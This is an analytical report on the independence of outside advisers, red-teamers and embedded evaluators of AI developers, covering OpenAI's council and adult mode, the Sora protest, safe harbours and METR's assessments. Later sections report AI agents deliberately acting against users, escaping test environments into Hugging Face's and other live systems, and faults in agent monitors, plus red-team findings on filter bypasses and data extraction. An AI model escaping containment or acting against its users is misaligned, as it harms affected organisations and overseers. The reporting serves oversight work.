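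| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Some thought erotica did not fit OpenAI's mission, and a senior employee left over it. | Staff had been uneasy since October, and work continued. |
| Investors | Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". | Two unnamed people are the source, and the dates of the objections are unknown. |
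| Age checks | OpenAI's software at one point took about 12% of minors for adults. | OpenAI defended its accuracy as normal for the industry. |
| Training | Models trained to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain, and some output described illegal acts. | This explains a delay better than an indefinite halt. |
| Strategy | OpenAI closed its Sora video app the same week and said it was dropping "side quests". | This doesn't explain why OpenAI said it needed research on emotional attachment. |
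| The council | All eight members objected in January. | OpenAI said it would go ahead, and still planned to in mid-March. |

The change of strategy is the explanation that best fits the timing. OpenAI dropped two consumer products within days of each other, and it had already cited other priorities when it postponed adult mode at the start of the month. A company that wanted to focus on coding assistants and other tools for work had little reason to keep developing a difficult feature.

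Investors' objection may also have mattered a great deal. The Next Web suggests that it was decisive, although this is the publication's interpretation. Investors had new reasons to worry in early 2026. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business. Grok, a rival chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had recently caused an outcry by producing fake sexual images of real people, including children.

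The technical problems made those risks worse. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would have treated roughly 12 million of them as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal no such system would ever be completely foolproof. That is true, but each percentage point of error would still have given about a million minors access. Investors who already doubted the feature was worth the trouble would have found this hard to overlook.

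Staff opposition alone is a weaker explanation. In early January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy and had opposed adult mode. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* reports that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister calls the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The company kept developing the feature for more than two months after firing her.

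### What the council can take credit for

The best evidence for the council's influence is OpenAI's stated reason, that it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding about the product. Emotional dependence had been one of the council's two main objections. Still, OpenAI's reason matches that objection much less closely than Philadelphia's Model Cities application matched the residents' text, which it copied word for word. Employees had also raised similar worries about compulsive use and damage to real relationships, the lawsuits had drawn attention to the same danger, and Altman had mentioned unhealthy attachments in October.

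Research is also a more flattering reason than money, so OpenAI might have given it even if executives had mostly been thinking about investors and coding tools. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes pushback from staff and investors but doesn't mention the council. A short news report can easily leave out a minor cause, so the omission is only weak evidence that the council didn't influence the decision.

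The council may have influenced OpenAI indirectly, through people with more power. Once the Journal published the objection, any investor could read that OpenAI's own experts had warned it about suicide. If a user had later died after erotic conversations with ChatGPT, the family's lawyers could have argued that the company knew of the danger and launched anyway. A documented warning can therefore make a decision riskier even if the people who gave it have no authority. This would fit with the reversal coming soon after the Journal's story, but nobody has produced evidence that executives or investors reasoned this way. Publicity also can't explain the postponement in early March, which came before the story.

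The council deserves credit for clearly warning about harms that OpenAI later said it needed to study, but probably not for the company's eventual reversal. OpenAI rejected the advice and changed course only when it was cutting back on side projects generally. Minutes or messages from March showing that executives relied on the council's objection would be a good reason to revise this judgement.

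### The council and the feature since March

The council was still advising OpenAI in May 2026, when the company introduced Trusted Contact. The feature lets adults name someone OpenAI may alert if its reviewers think the user is at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits guidance from the council, among others, and quotes council member Munmun De Choudhury, who said she was "encouraged" by the feature. In April, Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European child-safety site, also described the council as guiding OpenAI's ongoing work.

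De Choudhury may well think Trusted Contact is a good idea, and it addresses a danger the council had warned about. But OpenAI's post did not mention that the council had unanimously opposed adult mode four months earlier. Readers who knew this would have had more reason to believe the praise.

OpenAI's page about the council now lists six members, although Engadget counted eight in March. The page doesn't explain the difference. Two people may have left, but that wouldn't show that they resigned in protest.

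OpenAI has neither launched adult mode nor formally cancelled it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of ChatGPT for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. More accurate age estimates could weaken the council's argument about minors, but they would not address emotional dependence in adults. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), that OpenAI had set no launch date for adult mode and the existing restrictions still applied.

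### Publicity, timing and readiness to resign

Neither company gave way while the objection was private, and the size of the majority made no obvious difference. Axon overrode a vote of 8 to 4, and OpenAI overrode all eight of its advisers. Axon's advisers made their case under their own names within days. The public learned of the OpenAI council's objection about two months after the meeting, and only because someone had told newspaper reporters.

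That delay could easily have made the objection useless. Under Altman's original schedule, adult mode would have launched in December, before the January meeting at which the council opposed it. Technical problems and OpenAI's other priorities delayed the launch, so the council's advice could still affect it. Axon's board advised much earlier, discussing armed drones for over a year and voting before Smith announced anything. But Smith then announced a different and larger project, so even early advice did not determine what the company did.

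In both cases, the chief executive publicly promised a product that was far from ready. Backing out of a public promise is embarrassing, but a company loses less by dropping a product it hasn't finished. Axon also had no face recognition on its cameras to remove in 2019. None of these decisions shows that an advisory board can stop something that already earns a company a lot of money, which is probably harder.

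The two groups also differed in their readiness to leave. News reports do not mention any threat of resignation by OpenAI's council, even after the company said it would ignore the members' advice. They had weaker grounds for resigning than Axon's board did, because OpenAI had said from the start that it would make its own decisions. Resigning in January might still have put pressure on the company, because losing eight experts on mental health and technology over a warning about suicide would have been very bad publicity when it already faced lawsuits over users' deaths.

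The members who stayed got the result they wanted and can still advise on features like Trusted Contact. But they could not have known in January that OpenAI would shelve the feature they opposed, and their staying was probably not the reason it did. Their continued membership also let OpenAI keep citing the council as a sign of its care for users.

The evidence that collective resignation works comes mainly from Axon. A rough comparison is Alessandro Acquisti's lone withdrawal from Google's council, which did not stop Google from carrying on. Nine people leaving together with a detailed public statement would plausibly have more effect than one person leaving quietly, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much the number of people mattered.

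A board can also resign en masse only once. Axon had a replacement council within three months, and the company had no obligation to choose members who would be as willing to leave.

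## How free are invited red-teamers to criticise?

Unlike advisers, who mostly judge a product from briefings, red-teamers get to use it, sometimes months before the public does, and can report exactly what it does wrong. But the developer picks them, decides which version of the model they see and usually makes them promise confidentiality. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI, whose testers have criticized it quite freely after a release. Some who took their complaints elsewhere before a release lost their access.

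### How an invited test runs

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Staff first decide which risks to examine, such as biased answers or help with cyberattacks, and then recruit people who know about them, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, OpenAI also invited applications to a standing network of testers. It looked for expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety and no conflicts of interest. These criteria don't exclude critics, but OpenAI alone decided who met them.

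Staff then choose which version of the model to share. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do but behaves differently from the eventual product, while a nearly finished version is more realistic but leaves less time for changes. Testers record each worrying exchange, often rating how serious it is, but the procedure gives them no vote on the release. OpenAI's staff then work out whether the examples break an existing policy, whether to write a new one, and which examples to turn into automated tests for later models.

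OpenAI paid network members for their time and left them free to publish other research. But a non-disclosure agreement covered their project work, and OpenAI warned that this work might stay confidential indefinitely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) associates independent evaluation with a lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. By that standard, a tester on OpenAI's terms is closer to a contractor than to an independent evaluator.

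The test is private quality control until the company publishes its safety document for the model, which OpenAI calls a system card, and says there that outside experts took part. That statement makes the test a public credential. Ahmad and colleagues list public trust and "the legitimacy of AI risk assessments" among the benefits of red-teaming.

The statement shows that experts tested the model, but not whether they thought it was ready. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) commendably made this distinction when it thanked 41 testers by name and added that taking part was "not an endorsement" of OpenAI's deployment plans or policies. Still, the testing itself counts in the company's favour. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries had tested its GPT-4o model. The Future of Life Institute's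 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". That may be a fair reward for a thorough process, but the number of testers does not show how many of them advised against release.

### The case for inviting testers

When invited testers find faults, a company can fix them before release. DALL-E 2's testers found a way past its filters against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice, and OpenAI built safeguards against this. Ahmad and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, report both cases. Their claims are easy to believe, because a company has little reason to release a product with an embarrassing fault that it can remove. OpenAI's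 staff might still have found the same faults eventually.

Some findings are also dangerous to publish. Andrew White, a chemical engineer who tested GPT-4, got it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Publishing the details immediately might have helped someone poison people.

This is a good reason to keep the details of a fault secret, at least until the company has fixed it, but a much weaker reason to stop testers from saying that a model isn't ready. White later described the finding to a newspaper, which printed no recipe. OpenAI's contracts with testing organisations don't clearly separate dangerous details from general criticism. According to extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the terms of the contract and anything an organisation produces with an unreleased model are confidential, and the organisation needs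 written approval before it publishes. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. A fairer contract would let the company remove dangerous details but not remove or change the tester's overall judgement.

### The testers of GPT-4

Many of GPT-4's testers spoke openly about the model after its release. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) draws on interviews with more than a dozen of the about 50 testers, conducted a month after the release. They had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and OpenAI had paid most of them about $100 an hour. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions. Boru Gollo, a Kenyan lawyer and the only African tester, described prejudiced answers. Others praised OpenAI, and those who had tested the model's security said its answers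 became considerably safer during the test. Payment evidently did not stop testers from criticising the model, but by then they could no longer affect the decision to launch it.

*Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023) is Nathan Labenz's account of raising concerns with OpenAI before GPT-4's release. Labenz co-founded Waymark, a video company that used OpenAI's models, and got access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022. He asked to join the red team, then tested the model unpaid for two months, working about 80 hours a week. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch, but that the company did not have the model under control and its successors might be too dangerous to release. When he asked what conditions a model had to meet before release, staff would not tell him.

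Friends in AI safety research suggested that Labenz approach OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another tester he had consulted then told OpenAI about their conversation. Staff removed Labenz from the red team, saying he had been talking to people outside the company. The board member wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and would handle the matter herself from then on.

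The essay gives Labenz's account without comment from OpenAI. Even by his account, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint, because he had discussed an unreleased model with friends who worked elsewhere. But the board's job is to oversee management, so a board member is hardly an outsider. If a confidentiality rule stops testers from speaking to the board, management controls what the board learns about the product.

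Labenz does not claim that his warning changed anything. A few weeks after his removal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and better safeguards than he had seen in testing, which reassured him. But one fault he had found, that the model would help with targeted email fraud, lasted about a year. In November 2023, the newest version of GPT-4 refused his original request but still complied with a subtler one.

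He first told his story publicly on 22 November, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the same month OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. He says he waited because he did not want to publicise criminal uses of the model and worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the same pressure on testing organisations, which may avoid awkward findings because they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model.

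Labenz is one of the 41 people thanked in the GPT-4 report. Readers in March 2023 could not have known that OpenAI had removed him from the red team, so they could easily have taken his silence as a sign that he was satisfied, even though it was weak evidence of his views.

### The Sora protest

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator. They were among roughly 300 artists OpenAI had given free early access. The group put a working version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with an open letter. Users made 217 videos before OpenAI shut off access for all the artists about three hours later. Goldman (2024) points out in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the group shared a connection to Sora, not the model itself, and that sharing the model would have done OpenAI far more damage.

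In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues accused OpenAI of "art washing", or using artists to promote Sora as a useful tool for art. OpenAI had promised to make them early testers, red-teamers and creative partners. Instead, they wrote, hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion, and only a few would win a competition to have their films screened. They also objected to needing OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. They were not opposed to AI in art and recommended several open-source video generators.

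OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". It said that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development by helping to prioritise new features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting them through grants, events and other programmes.

The first part of this reply doesn't really answer the complaint, because a voluntary programme can still be mainly publicity. OpenAI's approval of the videos is easier to defend, because Sora was unfinished and a tester might have made something harmful or revealed a feature early. But approval also let OpenAI choose what the public saw of its product, and outsiders don't know how often it refused.

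It is also hard to tell how many of the artists agreed with the protest. Fewer than twenty people signed the letter by name, along with an unknown number of anonymous testers. The rest may have been happy with the arrangement or wanted to keep their access. When Artnet asked the group whether they were worried about repercussions, they declined to answer. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) says that the protesters had knowingly given up access to Sora and any future OpenAI programme.

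Thirteen days after the protest, OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) cited feedback from more than 300 users in over 60 countries. Its section on lessons from early artist access did not mention the protest, but it did give an example of the artists' influence. After they explained how a visible watermark limited their work, OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without one, while keeping hidden data about each video's origin. The artists may well have changed that decision, but it also made the product more attractive and made it less obvious that a video came from AI.

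A separate group of red-teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 of Sora's outputs for OpenAI. They found gaps in its filters, and OpenAI says it used their findings to tighten the safeguards. So the programme as a whole probably made Sora safer. The protest brought the artists' complaints wide press coverage, but there is no public evidence that it changed how OpenAI pays testers or approves their work.

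### An open test at DEF CON

In 2023, organisers at DEF CON, a large hackers' convention, let attendees test models from several companies. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the exercise, later published a report on the results. Attendees tested the models in short sessions and had no long relationship with any of the companies to protect.

This openness limited how deeply people could test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares DEF CON with five exercises run by companies. Crowds of testers typically had less than an hour for each task, and people at live events could complete only one. They concentrated on faults that were easy to produce, so more complex risks might go completely untested. GPT-4's experts had fewer limits on time, and some had access to versions of the model without safeguards. The paper suggests giving a large crowd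 open-ended instructions, much more time and computing power, and help from experts, a combination none of the six exercises tried.

### When is red-teaming "security theater"?

In the same survey, researchers examined whether red-teaming deserves the trust regulators place in it. The five company exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. For each exercise, the researchers asked what the organisers meant by red-teaming, which version of the model they tested, which risks they looked for, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what the findings led to. They also classified 104 research papers on attacking and testing AI models.

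All six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led the developer to withhold the model. Only three resulted in public examples of the behaviour, and only one in the release of its full set of 38,961 attacks. None disclosed its complete costs. Developers often said so little about their remedies that outsiders could not tell whether they had dealt with the faults.

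Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming comes close to "security theater" when people offer it as an answer to every worry about a model's safety. They warn that it can become "approval-stamping", in which a company reassures people by saying it did the test but gives no details of what it found or fixed. They propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after a test. Beforehand, for instance, the organisers should say what level of risk they would accept. Afterwards, they should say who is responsible for each repair and how anyone will check that it worked.

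The absence of a blocked release is less damning than it sounds, because some of the models were already public and a company that repairs a fault may no longer have a reason to hold the model back. The researchers also found their cases by searching published reports and news stories, so they may have missed tests that quietly stopped a product. Their point about power is more worrying. They argue that conflicts of interest may keep a company's own testers from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually can't make it happen. Ahmad and colleagues partly agree, writing that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning limits on acceptable risk set by someone other than the developer.

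### A safe harbour for uninvited testers

People can also test a released model without asking permission. They choose their own questions and sign no confidentiality agreement, but they usually need an account, which the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that public-interest researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's pictures. Companies' terms of service also forbade much of the behaviour that safety researchers need to test, so the researchers risked being sued.

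The researchers proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its model in good faith and followed its rules for reporting faults. Those rules would typically require testers to protect users' privacy, report problems promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend these testers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Universities or non-profits could vet testers in advance, so that the company did not choose its own critics.

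One worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on a later review of what the person did, so someone who misused a model would not qualify. They also insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. A company's promise not to sue would still leave researchers open to prosecution by the state.

Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to outside research were generally muted. OpenAI's response to one paper was a rare exception. Researchers told the company that they could get ChatGPT to reveal its training data, then waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI reduced the problem only after the paper came out, and it also changed its terms of use to forbid that kind of attack. A 90-day wait is a reasonable compromise between safety and openness, and a deadline may also encourage repairs.

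### What had developers adopted by 2026?

Almost immediately after reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues say the draft prompted the change, though they found the scope of the new protection unclear. The researchers got this concession without joining a board or a testing programme.

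Wider adoption has been slow. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. None of the seven developers in Longpre and colleagues' study offered comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, a university research institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* still recommended safe harbours in January 2026. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* still described researchers as risking lost access or legal threats, but it relied on the 2024 study, so it is weak evidence about current policies.

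HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report software flaws, has published a standard text that developers could adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A developer that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith AI research and waives any terms of service that would restrict it. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne built on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers. HackerOne's page doesn't list which developers have adopted the statement.

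In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying members of the public who report certain safety flaws, such as ways to hijack an AI agent so that it leaks a user's private information. This gives uninvited testers somewhere to send their findings, but OpenAI did not mention protection from lawsuits or suspensions in its announcement. The public programme also excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for some jailbreaks, including those that could help someone make a biological weapon, but researchers have to apply to join.

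## Can evaluators working inside a company stay independent?

Red-teamers usually see little beyond the model itself. But some of the largest risks depend on things no user could observe, such as how closely a developer watches the AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) it uses in its own research. Outsiders need access inside the company to check these things, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving it to a few.

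Most of them came from third-party evaluators, organisations that test developers' models or check their safety claims. A prominent one is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can learn far more than an advisory board, but the company still decides whether to let them in.

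### What evaluators need from developers

Evaluators need the developer's permission before they can start. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, described how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". OpenAI promises in its safety framework to work with evaluators "when available and feasible", as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Wording like this lets the developer decide when an evaluation is appropriate, and it may refuse one if the last evaluator caused it trouble.

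Evaluators also need time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have limited what evaluators can see and demanded results on very tight deadlines. Someone who gets a few days with a model can report the faults they found, but can't say much about whether there are others.

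Evaluators can do without developers' money more easily than they can do without access to their models. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It does use large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. With this much funding, METR could afford to pay for more of its own computing, but donations can't secure access to unreleased models, so it still depends on developers' goodwill.

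Evaluators also have social ties to developers. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Many people in both groups know one another and think about AI risks in similar ways. Kwak expected regulators to side with an industry under these conditions.

METR's staff wanted to dispel the idea that METR officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it saw anything really concerning. METR had done its early tests under non-disclosure agreements and said it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. People who believed METR had this oversight role would have taken its silence as stronger evidence of safety than it was.

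### The first assessments and the summer's incidents

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report, published that May, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

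In March, a METR employee also spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems, and report that it found several faults nobody had known about.

Evaluators could already disagree with a developer publicly. Anthropic had argued in a February report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its original review of that argument, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR later updated the review and made both versions available, with an explanation of the differences.

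In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the live systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and, on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, says the main cause was a failure to contain the tests, not a deliberate attack by the models.

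METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR took no payment, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. This was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues say were often unreliable. The investigators also could not question the model involved.

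METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, so METR could tell the public a good deal about what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had responded well. Some readers objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after setting very restrictive terms. That complaint about OpenAI seems fair, though METR published the restrictions, so readers of its report could take them into account.

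In September, METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents too, and to publish both its findings and the terms of its access. METR's list of updates included no such report by 5 November, but the list also omits the OpenAI investigation, so METR may have published one without listing it.

### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

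METR published its views in July on how outsiders should investigate such incidents and what access they might need, so its advice may have prompted the companies' later promises. But Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promises to mounting public and political pressure, which explains them at least as well. The incidents had embarrassed both companies, and Illinois had just passed a law that will require outside audits. METR's earlier pilots probably influenced what the companies promised more than their decision to promise anything.

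On 13 October, Reuters reported that people involved in the industry's push for independent reviews were fighting over what evaluators could make public. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, so the two sides had probably been discussing terms for some time, which makes it less likely that the announcement was a concession to the bad press.

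Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It said evaluators could instead see this information and give the public their evidence and conclusions. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Besides METR, it named SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Accenture.

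### What the public got to read

METR's terms differed a great deal from one assessment to the next, as three examples from before and after the September promises show.

 

| Assessment | What METR could see | Anthropic's or OpenAI's power over the text | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July and August | Agents' messages and transcripts, over six days on site | Could redact non-public information | Removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
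| Anthropic's report on misalignment, reviewed 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| The pace of Anthropic's research, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review came from an engagement that began before Anthropic announced its new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of their text. That is good evidence about this one review, but almost no evidence about how Anthropic would use a veto, because a vetoed review never appears.

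Suppose a company commissions 100 reviews, half of them unfavourable, and vetoes the publication of 40 unfavourable ones. The public then sees 60 reviews, 50 of them favourable, and the evaluator behind each one can truthfully say that the company removed nothing from it. Evaluators need the right to disclose vetoes, or the published reviews will make the company look better than it deserves.

In November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could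 not discuss.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Some of the supporting evidence is public, including an estimate of 1.9 times based on benchmark scores.

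The redactions matter because METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing ways to build AI faster could make everyone less safe, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead.

The arrangement still gave METR room to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said the company might plausibly have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. If Anthropic tightens its precautions and cites this review, METR will have a good claim to have influenced the company. The review was only a month old in early December, which is too soon to judge its influence.

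These terms have also had an easy test so far, because METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would put much more pressure on both organizations.

On 22 October, METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents. According to METR, they found several new faults. A developer has an interest in fixing such faults, so embedded evaluators probably influence technical details more easily than decisions about whether to release a model.

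### Rules for staying independent

Evaluators and researchers have proposed standard terms, so that each organisation doesn't have to negotiate from scratch with a much richer company. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. SecureBio helped write it and has explained how it applies the standard to its own work. The table compares AEF-1 and SecureBio's stated practice with the proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* and those by Charnock and colleagues.

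| | AEF-1 | SecureBio | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Minimise conflicts of interest | Sometimes charges for costs; discloses this; payment never depends on results | Disclose financial ties; look urgently for payment models that reduce dependence | Agree terms protecting independence in advance |
| Equity and jobs | People with direct equity in the company, or whose immediate family has it, stand aside | Discloses other conflicts; gives developers no control over its work | Waiting periods for people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction | Waiting periods as one way to protect company secrets |
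| Access | Enough access and resources for the work | Asks for near-final models and ones without safeguards; says if access fell short | Deep access to non-public information, in proportion to the audit | The same as employees doing similar work; the company explains any refusal |
| Company's reply | Evaluator keeps control of the analysis | Company sees the report first and can point out confidential business information | Company can correct factual errors but not unduly influence conclusions | Company sees the report first and later publishes its response |
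| Publication | Open about methods and results, while protecting sensitive information | Own report alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate | Public summary or redacted report; full version for the board and sometimes regulators | Detailed report at least every three months; narrow right to redact |

They agree that a company should see a report before publication but should not control its conclusions. This is sensible because outsiders make mistakes and a company may know that a number is wrong. SecureBio states this limit most clearly, writing that developers have no authority to redact results to hide poor performance. In November, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact. METR did meet their condition that evaluators say whether redactions affect the conclusions.

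The evaluators differ more over payment. METR's refusal of company money is the cleanest solution, but it works only while donors are generous, and few organisations could raise $71 million. SecureBio's approach, in which payment doesn't depend on an evaluation's results, is easier to copy, though an evaluator that charges fees might still worry about whether the company will hire it again.

AEF-1's equity rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover every commercial interest. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. American law already bars financial auditors from selling many services to the companies they audit. A rule like this would matter more to a consulting firm such as Accenture than to a non-profit funded by donations.

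It is hard to know how many evaluators work on terms like these. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* judged independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret. SecureBio's statement describes its own conduct, and outsiders can check only parts of it, such as whether SecureBio publishes separate reports. It published one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Charnock and colleagues make the most extensive proposals for what should happen after an evaluator finds a problem. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These measures would have helped Nathan Labenz, who lost his place on OpenAI's red team after he approached a board member about GPT-4.

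### Does working on the developer's terms invite capture?

Kalkar and colleagues object that the practice relies on the goodwill of a few powerful companies. They fear that evaluators could "appear formally independent while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms". They compare the market for evaluations to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

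This comparison fits evaluators who charge fees better than it fits METR. But even without paying anyone, a developer could seek out a lenient evaluator by offering the best access to whichever organisation it found easiest to work with.

They also object to the questions evaluators ask. Embedded evaluators mostly look for catastrophic risks, while an employer or a school needs to know whether a particular product treats people fairly and works reliably. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic as an example of a developer setting the agenda. Under the bill, the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

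METR exists to work on catastrophic risk, and it did not take up the subject on developers' instructions. Still, a developer can choose to invite evaluators whose worries it shares. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described something similar, with companies promoting academics who already agreed with them. Kalkar and her colleagues have their own interest in the question, since they work for organisations that might benefit if the law created more demand for other kinds of evaluation. That is a reason to check their argument, most of which holds up.

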